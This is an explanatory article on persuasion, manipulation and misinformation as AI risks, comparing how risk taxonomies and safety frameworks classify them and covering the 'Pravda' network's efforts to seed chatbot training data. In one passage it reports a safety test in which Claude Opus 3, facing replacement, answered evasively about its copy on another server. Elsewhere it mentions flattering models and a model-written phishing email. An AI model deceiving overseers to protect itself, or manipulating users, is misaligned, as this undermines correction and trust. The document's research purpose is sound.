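# Persuasion and Manipulation as a Category of AI Risk, and the Place of Misinformation in It

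## The terms, and the documents that use them

Persuasion and manipulation is a category of AI risk in which AI systems, or people using them, change what others believe or do in ways that cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with more than 100 contributing experts, reports that hundreds of millions of people encounter AI-generated content every day through chat assistants, social media, customer service bots and companion apps. Much of the resulting influence is harmless or useful. The category covers the rest, from a chatbot that flatters a user into a bad decision to a government's covert campaign on social media.

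Misinformation is false or misleading content that someone produces or shares without intending to deceive. It can do as much damage as a deliberate lie. It is hard to classify, and some lists of AI risks group it with manipulation while others keep the two separate. The choice matters because developers and lawmakers attach duties to some of these terms and not to others.

### Words for influence

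*Persuasion* is changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether fair or unfair. Bengio and colleagues include rational argument, emotional appeals and appeals to authority, but not force or coercion. One of their examples comes from an experiment in which researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4 to weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. A participant wrote that burning jet fuel could not have melted the steel in the towers that fell on 11 September 2001. The model replied that steel can fail without melting, since it loses about half its strength at 650 degrees Celsius. The participant could check that figure and reject the argument if it was wrong. This makes the reply an example of *rational persuasion*, which is persuasion by honest reasons that the person can inspect and reject.

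*Manipulation* is influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding. A companion app manipulates a lonely user if it sends a guilt-inducing message whenever they try to log off, so that they stay longer without quite noticing why. This is manipulation even if every sentence in the messages is true. Researchers disagree about where legitimate influence becomes manipulation.

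*Deception* means causing false beliefs in others, and some definitions also require intent. In one safety test, researchers told Anthropic's model Claude Opus 3 to defend its goal at all costs, then showed it messages suggesting that it was about to be replaced. When asked how a copy of it had ended up on another server, the model favoured being vague in its written reasoning and answered that it was not entirely sure how that could have happened. Deception is a common tool of manipulation, but manipulation doesn't require it, as the companion app shows.

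### Words for content

A voter asks a chatbot when the polling station closes, gets the wrong hour, and passes it on to the neighbours. That is *misinformation*. A campaign worker who generates a fake news report with the same wrong hour, to keep the other side's voters at home, has produced *disinformation*: false or misleading content that someone produces or spreads on purpose to deceive. The false statement is identical in the two cases. (Definitions differ over whether the intent that counts is an intent to deceive or an intent to harm.)

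*Malinformation* is true content that someone uses to do harm, such as a candidate's real medical records published a week before the vote. A fact-checker would find nothing to correct in them. The term comes from a framework for the Council of Europe that sorts content by whether it is false and whether the person sharing it means harm. First Draft's *One year on, we're still not recognizing the complexity of information disorder* summarises the framework.

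The European Commission's *On the European democracy action plan* (2020) distinguishes these categories because they call for different remedies. If people share a falsehood with friends and family in good faith, a government can mostly respond with reliable information and encouragement to check sources. If someone means harm, the Commission wants a tougher response, and for foreign campaigns it proposes penalties for the perpetrators, up to sanctions for repeat offenders.

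An *influence operation* is a coordinated, usually covert campaign to shift opinion or behaviour in a population, such as one in which a hundred fake accounts post AI-written praise of the same party. Such campaigns often spread disinformation, but they don't have to. The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, made this point in *Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference* (2021), which proposed its title phrase as a replacement for "disinformation" when foreign actors are involved. The EEAS defines the threat as a pattern of behaviour that is intentional, coordinated and mostly not illegal. Its examples include fake accounts and the online harassment of critics, neither of which requires a false news story.

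"Manipulation" has a second meaning in that phrase. The EEAS uses it to mean tampering with the information environment so that people get a distorted picture of what is true or of what the public thinks. In most writing on AI, it means steering a particular person. A document can use both senses within a page.

### Words for false identities and for theft

*Impersonation* is posing as a particular real person or organisation, for example by phoning a woman using a clone of her son's voice. Legal definitions can be narrower than this ordinary meaning. A rule from the FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, forbids anyone to "materially and falsely pose as" a government body, a business, or an officer of either. That wording does not cover the phone call, because the son is none of these.

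*Social engineering* means getting past security by deceiving people rather than by breaking software. For example, a caller might claim to be from the IT department and talk an employee into reading out a login code. The security glossary kept by NIST, the US standards agency, gives several definitions of the term. Some cover only tricking a person into revealing information such as a password, while others also include gaining unauthorised access and committing fraud.

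*Phishing* is the use of messages that pose as a trusted sender to obtain credentials, money or access. The definitions in NIST's *phishing* entry centre on sensitive information, such as bank account numbers, so a fake invoice that only asks for payment fits them less well than it fits ordinary usage. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a phishing email that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote from an AI-written profile of its target. The email compliments the recipient on a recent paper, proposes a research collaboration and links to the project details. Security specialists would call it *spear phishing* because it is tailored to one person.

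*Fraud* is deceiving someone to obtain money or another advantage, as when a seller takes payment for concert tickets that do not exist. *Scam* is the everyday word for much the same thing. Fraud does not require impersonation, since the ticket seller may be using their own name.

### One act, several labels

These terms describe different aspects of an event, and an investigator needs different facts to apply each one.

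| Term | What it describes | What an investigator has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, disinformation, malinformation | Content, and the state of mind behind it | Is it false, and what did the person spreading it intend? |
| Persuasion, manipulation | A way of influencing someone | How did the influence work, and did the target understand it? |
| Deception | A false belief and its cause | What did the target come to believe, and why? |
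| Impersonation | A false identity | Who was really speaking? |
| Social engineering | A route past security | Did the attacker go through a person? |
| Phishing, fraud | What the deceiver wants | Was the aim a password, money or access? |
| Influence operation | The organisation behind many acts | Did the actors coordinate, and did they hide it? |

Suppose a clerk in a finance department gets a call in the cloned voice of the chief executive, saying that a secret acquisition closes tonight and the clerk must transfer the deposit now. The call is impersonation because the caller uses the chief executive's voice, and deception because there is no acquisition. It is also manipulation, because the secrecy and the deadline keep the clerk from stopping to check. It is social engineering because the caller uses an employee to get around the company's payment controls, and fraud because the caller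 wants the money.

Changing one detail removes some of the labels and leaves the rest. If the real chief executive makes the same call in order to steal the deposit, the call is still fraud but no longer impersonation. If the clerk believes the story and tells a colleague about the acquisition, the colleague hears misinformation, although it began as a deliberate lie. Overlapping labels also complicate incident counts, since a tally of voice clones and a tally of frauds would both include the original call, and adding them would count it twice.

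### Taxonomies and safety frameworks

Two kinds of document use these words. A *risk taxonomy* is an organized list of the harms AI may cause, meant for describing and comparing them. A large example, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository*, draws more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and classifications and sorts them by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains. It also sorts them by cause: whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after the system's release. A debatable placement in such a list may skew a count or send a reader to the wrong heading, but the harm is still in the database and nobody's obligations change.

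A *safety framework* is a document in which an AI developer states which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set threshold. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, which evaluates AI models. The developer usually starts with a threat model, a plausible path from the AI model to a catastrophe. It uses this to set a *capability threshold*, the level of ability at which the framework requires extra safeguards. One of OpenAI's thresholds is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The developer then tests its models, typically during training and both before and after release. If a model gets close to the threshold, the developer guards the model's files more tightly against theft and restricts what users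 can do with it. Nine of the twelve frameworks also set conditions for holding back a release.

Three more terms recur in these documents. A *capability* is something a model can do, a *propensity* is something it tends to do, and *misuse* is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) illustrates the difference between capability and propensity with a system that communicates very well but has little inclination to manipulate, and is therefore less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks than its skill alone would suggest. Methods for measuring propensities are still new. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) uses written instructions to push a model along a scale from −3 to +3, scores its responses, and estimates its propensity from the scores.

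The difference between capability and propensity matters especially for manipulation. A model that can write a moving appeal for a vaccination campaign can probably write one for a fraudster, so a high score on a persuasion test shows what someone who wanted to misuse the model could get it to do. The same score is poor evidence of the model's propensity to manipulate its users' feelings when nobody has asked it to. Safety frameworks mostly set their thresholds by capability.

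Before a developer can set any threshold, it has to decide which harms its framework covers. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says a risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. The severity criterion can be hard to meet. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* gives, as one example of severe harm, a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A million frauds of $2,000 each would total $2 billion, but no single fraud would come close to $1 billion.

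A scope definition therefore matters far more in a safety framework than in a taxonomy. When a harm falls outside the scope, the developer sets no threshold for it. Under that framework, the developer need not test for the harm before release, or hold the model back if some other test gives a bad result for that harm. The harm may still be covered elsewhere. When OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it would address the risk through its Model Spec (its published rules for how its models should behave), limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

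People outside the company disagreed about whether that was enough. One critic told Fortune (2025) that downgrading deception was a mistake at a time when language models were becoming more persuasive. A safety researcher with no tie to OpenAI, who spoke anonymously, thought it reasonable to leave disinformation and other malicious persuasion to the terms of service. The researcher argued that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a vaguer, more ambivalent danger than help with a chemical or biological weapon. The researcher seems right that testing is difficult. An influence operation depends on accounts, audiences and timing that a laboratory cannot easily reproduce, and monitoring can detect things that a test would miss. But monitoring starts only once people are using the model, so it cannot give anyone a reason to delay the release.

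Including a risk in a framework's scope does not guarantee a test for it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four categories of systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI sets out three tiers of model capability for each of the other categories but none for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and says that monitoring after release may suit the risk better than evaluating models beforehand.

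## How risk taxonomies group these harms

A risk taxonomy needs a criterion for sorting harms, such as whether someone intended the harm, what it damaged, or what technique the deceiver used. The criterion is rarely explicit in the finished taxonomy, and the easiest way to find it is to compare where several taxonomies place the same falsehood.

Suppose that on the morning of an election, voters in a town learn that their polling station has moved from the school to the library. It hasn't. The claim reaches them in five ways:

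- A chatbot gives the wrong address to a voter who asks.
- A resident who believes the chatbot reposts its answer to a neighbourhood group.
- A paid operative has an AI model write the claim in the style of forty invented locals, and posts all forty versions.
- A caller uses a clone of the local election official's voice to tell voters about the move.
- A fraudster sends an AI-written text with the false address and a link for "confirming your registration", which collects names, birth dates and identity numbers.

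A voter who believes any of the five goes to the library and may miss the vote. The main taxonomies still put them under headings as different as software reliability and information security.

### Lists that separate error from malice

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger et al., 2021), an early taxonomy, distinguishes mistaken from deliberate falsehood. It lists 21 risks in six areas. One area, misinformation harms, covers models that give people false or poor information without anyone intending it. This can happen because a language model learns which words are likely to follow others, and a likely sentence may be false. Another area, malicious uses, covers people who use a model to do harm. It includes disinformation that is cheaper to produce, fraud, and more targeted manipulation.

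Their follow-up, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), kept the split and marked each risk as either observed or anticipated. It listed fraud as anticipated. According to PromptRiskDB's *Facilitating fraud, scam and targeted manipulation*, a third-party copy of a database entry, the wording was that models "can potentially be used to increase the effectiveness of crimes". By 2026, Bengio and colleagues could cite executives who had authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters who used AI-generated fakes.

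The MIT AI Risk Repository inherited the same division. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) looked for the existing taxonomy that best fitted the risks they had collected, and added or changed categories when a risk did not fit. Their domain layer, which sorts risks by subject, started from the 2022 list by Weidinger and colleagues.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's web page *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* treats misinformation as its own domain, currently divided in two. "False or misleading information" (3.1) covers AI systems that inadvertently generate or spread falsehoods. "Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality" (3.2) covers personalised misinformation that leaves people seeing only what matches their existing beliefs, until they no longer share a set of facts.

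Deliberate deception falls under the malicious actors category. "Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale" (4.1) covers campaigns to manipulate politics, opinion and behaviour. "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" (4.2) covers using AI to gain a personal advantage over others, with examples such as plagiarism and humiliating sexual imagery.

The current web page numbers fraud 4.2 and cyberattacks 4.3, while Slattery and colleagues reverse the two numbers. The totals also differ by version. The database began with 43 source documents and had reached 1,612 risks from 65 documents by March 2025. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

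The repository's causal layer labels the same risks by *entity* (human or AI), *intent* and *timing*, with an "other" value in each field for unclear cases. The chatbot's wrong address would be labeled AI, unintentional and post-deployment, while the operative's forty posts would be labeled human, intentional and post-deployment. A researcher can combine the layers, for instance by searching the fraud subdomain for entries that list the AI system, not a person, as the cause.

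Whether a risk is intentional is often unclear in the literature. Slattery and colleagues coded each risk strictly as its source described it. In the March 2025 version, 34% of risks were coded as intentional and 35% as unintentional. The remaining 31% cannot be sorted by intent because it was not clearly specified in the source.

The same version gives a rough idea of what other authors have focused on. Misinformation accounts for 4% of the risks and malicious actors for 16%. About 51% of the source documents discuss disinformation and influence at scale, 40% discuss fraud, and 37% discuss false or misleading information. Only 16% discuss the loss of consensus reality. A low figure could mean that a danger is small, or just that few people have written about it.

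Manipulation has no domain of its own in the repository, so a researcher who wants every entry on it has to search at least five subdomains in three domains. It appears in the definitions of disinformation at scale and of fraud. It also appears under overreliance, where someone exploits a user's trust in an AI system, and in two subdomains of AI system safety, as a method that a system with goals of its own might use and as a dangerous capability.

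The *International AI Safety Report* uses a broader distinction than intent. It divides harms into those from misuse, those from malfunctions, and those from widespread use across society, though Bengio and colleagues say these categories overlap. The chatbot's wrong address is a malfunction, which the report covers under reliability, together with flawed code and misleading advice. The report has no separate section on misinformation.

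The malicious use category has a section on AI-generated content and criminal activity, followed by one on influence and manipulation. The first covers fake content that does harm, especially to individuals, by means other than manipulation. It includes fraud, blackmail, defamation, bullying and sexual deepfakes. The second covers changes in what people believe and do.

That boundary is hard to maintain, since a scam usually works by manipulating its victim. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the overlap with cross-references, and their section on influence reproduces a phishing email written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That section also discusses models that flatter users because their training rewarded approval, and companion apps that foster dependence because their developers optimised them for engagement. "Malicious use" is an awkward heading for these cases, since nobody involved need have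 meant any harm.

Bengio and colleagues place effects on human autonomy in a separate section, under systemic risks, next to effects on the labour market. There they discuss *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny, and early evidence that reliance on AI can weaken critical thinking. They also return to companion apps, because a small share of users show signs of increased loneliness. The companion app that sends guilt-inducing messages could appear in the section on influence because of the messages, and in the section on autonomy because of the dependence it creates.

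Bengio and colleagues' report and the EU AI Act define "systemic" risk differently. The report uses the term for risks that result from widespread deployment, and it classifies manipulation under malicious use instead. In the Act, the term refers to large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, which can include manipulation.

### Lists that do not sort by intent

NIST took a different approach in its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1, 2024), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use generative AI. One of the twelve risks it describes, information integrity, covers both misinformation and disinformation. NIST distinguishes the two by whether the falsehood is deliberate, but treats them together because either can damage the information that people rely on. Its example is a synthetic image of an explosion at the Pentagon that went viral and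 briefly pushed down the stock market. Some of the people who shared the image presumably believed it, and the traders who sold could not have known which ones.

Two other NIST categories, information security and *confabulation*, cover borderline cases. Information security includes phishing. Confabulation is false output that a model states with confidence, which most people call hallucination. A wrong address is a confabulation when the chatbot produces it and an information integrity problem once it circulates. NIST itself connects these two categories.

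Grouping error with deceit can hide how differently a remedy works on each. NIST emphasizes *content provenance*, the records of where content came from and how it has been altered. Good records could expose the cloned voice of the election official, but they wouldn't correct the wrong address the chatbot gave, because they would only confirm that the chatbot wrote the answer.

The grouping has also attracted political opposition. In July 2025, the White House called in *America's AI Action Plan* for NIST to remove references to misinformation from the AI Risk Management Framework, the general guidance that the profile accompanies. The plan did not call for removing references to fraud or impersonation. A government agency that lists misinformation as a risk may be accused of policing speech, which is much less likely to happen if it lists phishing.

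In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal and colleagues (2024) started from events instead of definitions, collecting about 200 cases of misuse reported between January 2023 and March 2024 and examining what people had done with the AI. Their list of tactics begins with the realistic depiction of human likeness: impersonating a real person, using someone's likeness without permission, running invented online personas (*sockpuppets*) and making sexual images of people without their consent. It then covers fabricated evidence and counterfeits, followed by the use of AI to produce content in bulk or tailor it to a target.

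They recorded the goal separately from the tactic, which I think is the most useful feature of the scheme.

Cloning a voice to sway an election and cloning one to empty a bank account both use the tactic of impersonation. Manipulating opinion was the most common goal, in about 27% of the cases, while scams and fraud made up about 18%.

Those shares reflect only the cases that get reported. A scam email that nobody recognises as AI-written doesn't make the news the way a celebrity deepfake does. Bengio and colleagues add that people and institutions often keep quiet about AI-enabled fraud out of embarrassment, so its true share may well be higher. The data include no honest errors, because Marchal and colleagues set out to collect misuse.

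### Where each version of the claim ends up

None of these authors classified the polling-station claim, so the placements below apply their published definitions to it.

| Version of the claim | MIT AI Risk Initiative | Bengio and colleagues | NIST | Weidinger and colleagues | Marchal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's error | Misinformation (3.1) | Malfunction: reliability | Confabulation, then information integrity if it spreads | Misinformation harms | Outside the list |
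| Good-faith repost | Misinformation (3.1), a loose fit | No clear place | Information integrity | Misinformation harms, a loose fit | Outside the list |
| Paid operative's posts | Disinformation at scale (4.1) | Malicious use: influence and manipulation | Information integrity | Malicious uses | Sockpuppets, bulk production |
| Cloned official's voice | Disinformation at scale (4.1) | Influence and manipulation; also crime, for the harm to the official | Information integrity | Malicious uses, for the script only | Impersonation |
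| Text that harvests identity data | Fraud and scams (4.2) | Crime, overlapping with influence | Information security | Malicious uses | Counterfeit, if it copies official branding |

The cloned voice is the hardest to classify. The MIT repository lists impersonation as an example of fraud only when the impersonator wants money. A caller who wants to keep people from voting fits better under disinformation at scale. If the same caller rings a single voter, "at scale" no longer applies, and the call looks more like targeted manipulation, which the repository puts in the fraud subdomain. Marchal and colleagues would call it impersonation in all these cases. Weidinger and colleagues wrote about language models, so their list covers the words of the call but not the voice.

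The repost fits poorly into almost all of these taxonomies. The resident used no AI to write it and meant no harm. The MIT definition of false information begins with AI systems that generate or spread it, and Bengio and colleagues discuss the unreliable chatbot but have no section on the people who pass its mistakes along. NIST covers the repost most clearly, because its category includes spreading false content as well as producing it. The gap matters because one repost to a large group could reach many more voters than the chatbot's original answer did.

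NIST puts phishing under information security, so the phishing text falls in a different category from the operative's posts, even though both contain the same false address. A company that assigned its staff by NIST's categories might send the text to its security team and the posts to whoever handles public information. If one group was behind both, neither team would see the whole operation.

The choice of taxonomy also changes the count. If an election produced 100 incidents, 20 of each version, the MIT scheme would class 40 as misinformation. Under NIST's, at least 60 would concern information integrity, or 80 if all the chatbot's errors spread. Marchal and colleagues would count 60 as misuse and leave out the other 40. Someone could therefore accurately report a misinformation rate of 40% or an information integrity rate of 80% for the same election.

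### How experts rated the categories

Saeri and colleagues used the MIT subdomains to find out which risks worry experts most. They ran a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. It began in September 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds by November.

The experts rated severity only for risks they considered themselves qualified to judge. Of the 272 experts, 71 claimed expertise in false information, 96 in disinformation and 93 in fraud. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that nobody adds new safeguards, and once assuming that governments and organisations take practical, cost-effective measures. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths,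 more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy. Every expert also chose the three of the 24 risks that concerned them most.

False information ranked fifth for severity, with a mean of 3.44 out of 5 and a 12.8% chance of catastrophe if nobody adds safeguards. Disinformation and fraud were both outside the top five. When the experts chose their greatest concerns, disinformation came third, chosen by 22.1% of them, and loss of consensus reality tied for fourth, at 21.6%. Neither false information nor fraud was among the five most common choices.

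PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* wrongly named fraud and scams as the leading concern, with 27%, but Saeri and colleagues give 26.8% to weapons and cyberattacks. The swapped numbers of the two subdomains may explain the error.

False information ranked fifth for severity, but it scored only 0.05 below the top risk on a five-point scale, and the four risks above it all scored between 3.47 and 3.49. The 12.8% estimate has a 95% interval of 8.9% to 18.1%. Different groups of experts rated different risks, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do.

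A more serious problem is that some experts seem not to have kept to the definition. The study defined false information for them as something AI systems generate or spread *inadvertently*. Yet one expert justified a severity rating by citing scams that cost Australia about $10 billion a year, and another wrote that false information keeps fascist governments in power. A third, explaining why the property sector is vulnerable, mentioned fraudsters who had sold houses they did not own. Saeri and colleagues selected the published comments partly because they reflected a pattern across several experts, so these are probably not isolated slips. The score of 3.44 is therefore weak evidence about inadvertent errors, because it seems to be at least partly a rating of fraud and propaganda.

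The polling-station claim would rank rather low on the severity scale. Under democratic norms, limited misinformation counts as negligible, widespread misinformation campaigns as minor, and systematic voter suppression as substantial, the middle level. One chatbot's mistake would be negligible, while a coordinated effort to misdirect voters across a country might be substantial. Financial losses can reach the top level more easily, because the scale allows for harm that accumulates. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold for catastrophic loss from $10 billion to $100 billion after pilot testing, since some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. Many small frauds can therefore add up to a severe harm on this scale, which they could not under OpenAI's single-incident example.

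The study does not show how experts would rate manipulation on its own. They gave the highest chance of catastrophe, 21.5%, to AI with dangerous capabilities, a category that includes persuasion and manipulation but also weapons development, cyber-offence and self-proliferation (a system spreading copies of itself). An expert thinking only of bioweapons would have rated the same item as one thinking only of mass persuasion.

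The experts also disagreed about who should deal with a polluted information environment. For most risks, the panel assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. One participant argued that the companies deploying AI in their products should bear the most responsibility for this risk, because they choose the distribution channels, default settings and ranking of content. Another thought the panel had overestimated what developers can technically do to prevent it. The polling-station repost supports both views to some extent, because a developer can make the chatbot more accurate but has no control over the neighbourhood group.

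### Intent, technique or victim

The main advantage of grouping by intent is that it separates honest falsehoods from malicious ones, which, as the European Commission argued, call for different remedies. Treating a resident who reposted a false claim like a paid operative would be unfair, and would probably make people reluctant to admit and correct their mistakes. AI errors also need a suitable remedy, so a chatbot that gives out wrong polling station addresses should be given access to the official list.

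However, intent is often unknown when somebody has to act. A town clerk whose polling station has flooded and someone who wants to keep the neighbourhood from voting can send a model the same request, word for word, for a notice saying that the polling station has moved. A developer can look for other signs, such as a request for forty versions in forty voices, but those show technique rather than intent.

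Technique is easier to observe and test. Without knowing what any future caller will want, researchers can play cloned voices to listeners and count how many they take for the real speaker. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, listeners mistook 80% of the cloned voices for the real speaker. But a technique is not harmful in itself. A candidate who has lost their voice to illness might openly campaign with a clone of it and harm nobody. And a false polling-place address in plain text needs no special technique, so a list built around cloned faces and voices can miss the simplest way to mislead a voter.

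Grouping harms by victim shows patterns that the other two approaches obscure. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic, and report that such content overwhelmingly targets women and girls. A list of techniques would put those videos beside a fake clip of a politician, making the pattern easy to miss. Grouping by victim would also help support services, because someone who has lost their identity data needs different help from someone who has lost a vote.

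Grouping harms by victim works less well when the victims are numerous or unaware. A phone call that uses a clone of an official's voice to send voters to the wrong building harms the official, the voters who go there and the candidate they would have supported. Some of those voters will blame their own memory and never report anything. The victim of an influence operation may be a whole electorate, so identifying the victim gives an investigator very little information.

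A database can record intent, technique and victim in separate fields. The MIT team already does this for intent, and could add the other two without moving any entries. A developer writing a safety framework needs categories that it can test before release, so technique suits it better than intent. It can test a model's factual accuracy separately, with no deceiver involved. An election office has to get the right polling address to the same voters before the polls close, whoever started the rumour, so NIST's single category is probably the most practical for it.

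## What separates misinformation from disinformation

### Harm, deceit and gain

*Information Disorder*, a 2017 Council of Europe report by Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan, sorts content by whether it is false and whether it is intended to harm. It reserves the word disinformation for false messages that someone knowingly shares to cause harm. It also separates the creation, production and distribution of a message, because each stage may involve different people with different motives. An official might invent a false story, a hired writer might turn it into an article, and a reader who believes the article might post the link.

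The European Commission's 2020 action plan defines disinformation more broadly, as false or misleading content that is spread with "an intention to deceive or secure economic ..." and that may cause public harm.

The two definitions can classify the same prank differently. Suppose a student makes a fake photo of a shark on a flooded motorway to see how many people fall for it. The student wants to deceive people but not harm them, so the photo is misinformation under Wardle and Derakhshan's definition. It is disinformation under the Commission's definition if it might cause public harm, for example by keeping drivers off an evacuation route.

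The Commission counts economic gain as a purpose of disinformation, and the word "or" in its definition makes that purpose sufficient on its own. The clause is older than the 2020 plan. The 2018 wording, given in Defense.info's *The EU Commission's Action Plan Against Disinformation* (2019), already covered falsehoods spread for money, and it expressly excluded inadvertent errors, satire, parody and clearly identified partisan news. The European Commission's current web page, *Online disinformation*, keeps the 2020 definition.

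Many scams therefore meet the definition. If a fraudster runs advertisements in which a deepfaked doctor sells a fake cancer cure, the content is false, the fraudster spreads it for money, and it may damage public health. A phishing email to one clerk fits less well, since the sender hardly "spreads" it and the loss is private. Meeting the definition changes little for a fraudster, because most of the measures in the Commission's plan target platforms and political campaigns. Police and banks have better tools against someone collecting bank transfers.

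The gain clause matters more for websites that publish AI-written articles to earn advertising money. Hello Rayo's *False information spread following Southport stabbings made by AI for profit* quotes a report which found evidence that such content had helped spread divisive falsehoods after the murders in Southport, England. The report calls the content misinformation. A site's owner may neither know nor care whether an article is true, and an owner who doesn't know it is false and doesn't wish to harm anyone is not spreading disinformation in Wardle and Derakhshan's sense. Under the Commission's wording, the article is disinformation because the owner publishes it for money. The plan's proposal to keep advertising off such sites would therefore apply, and that would probably hurt them more than any other remedy.

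The clause makes more sense if the gain has to come from the falsehood. Read literally, it would also cover a newspaper that prints an honest mistake, since newspapers publish for money too. The fake news site earns money because its invented stories attract clicks, whereas the newspaper would have sold as many copies with the right figure. This narrower reading also excludes ordinary chatbot errors, since people pay for a chatbot despite its mistakes.

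### Whose intent counts when a model is wrong

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the local hospital still has an emergency department, and it wrongly answers that the department has closed, though nobody asked it for a falsehood. The intent that decides whether this is misinformation or disinformation could be the model's, its developer's, the user's or that of whoever wrote the source.

When a chatbot says something false, the model usually has no aim that the falsehood would serve. Claude Opus 3's evasive answer in a safety test about its replacement is one exception, but a wrong answer about a hospital isn't evidence of a similar aim. If only the model's intent counted, nearly every chatbot falsehood would be misinformation rather than disinformation, including those that a government had planted.

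A developer knows that some of its model's answers will be wrong but does not want them to be. A court might find the developer careless, which is different from finding that it meant to deceive. If a developer instead instructs its model to deny that a massacre took place, each denial carries out the developer's intent, even though the user asked an honest question and the model has no purpose of its own.

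Sometimes the intent to deceive comes from the user. In the experiment behind NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers asked chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, when in fact Russia had shelled it. A confused reader could ask that in good faith, while a propagandist could ask it hoping to post the answer as a screenshot. All the chatbots rejected the premise, but if one had accepted it, the same answer would have misinformed the reader and given the propagandist material for disinformation.

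That leaves the source of the false claim about the hospital, which might be an outdated web page or someone who wanted to cause panic. It can also be unclear what the people behind a source intended. NPR describes research in which models gave more positive answers about China's government when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers attributed this to the government's control of the media. A censor thinking only of Chinese readers may have influenced the models as well.

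The difficulty mostly disappears if the test applies to each act of producing or sharing the claim, as Wardle and Derakhshan's separation of stages suggests. The chatbot's answer is then misinformation, and it would likewise be coded as unintentional under the MIT repository's causal layer. This holds even if the model found the claim in a propagandist's article, which is still disinformation. Labelling a claim once, by its origin, would mean that every neighbour who believed and shared it was spreading disinformation.

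### How a planted falsehood reaches a reader

The best-studied case of intent changing as information spreads is the "Pravda" network, a Moscow-based group of about 150 websites. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. It writes little of its own; Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that it republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

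Few people seem to read the network's sites. The Decoder found that one of them had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, concluded that the network was probably trying to reach AI models rather than human readers, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). Researchers use the term *LLM grooming* for publishing falsehoods in bulk so that large language models (LLMs) absorb them in training or find them when they search the web.

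This evidence of intent is indirect. A campaign aimed at machines would likely publish a huge number of articles that hardly anyone reads, but so would a contractor paid per article. In either case, the network spreads Kremlin claims on purpose, so what it publishes is disinformation. It is uncertain whether the network set out to deceive chatbots in particular.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit that tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. It reported that 33% of the answers repeated the false claims. The figure was widely cited, and other researchers soon challenged it.

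Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts or its coding rules. They also objected that it used obscure questions and counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that endorsed it. In their own test on 22 April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers.

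Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported the false claim, and Gemini produced about two thirds of those. Thirty-four answers, or 8%, cited Pravda sites, but just four of these used the site to support a falsehood. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to a disinformation campaign, but about ten treated the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports". A reader could easily conclude from these that the facts were unsettled.

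Almost all the citations appeared in answers to very specific questions, such as ones about supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues blame *data voids*, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so a chatbot that searches for them finds the propaganda. They argue that if grooming had worked, the Pravda sites should have turned up in answers to all kinds of questions.

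That last step is doubtful, because someone who wants chatbots to repeat a falsehood has good reason to choose a topic that nobody else covers. A successful campaign might therefore produce just this pattern. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create data voids artificially, and *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, cites earlier findings that hostile states may be targeting the voids. A data void explains how a falsehood gets into an answer but not whether somebody planted it, so a data void and a deliberate campaign can both be part of the explanation.

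Gaps in reliable information can also close. In an informal retest published by UTS (2025), an Australian university, ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two of the false stories NewsGuard had used and linked to fact-checkers.

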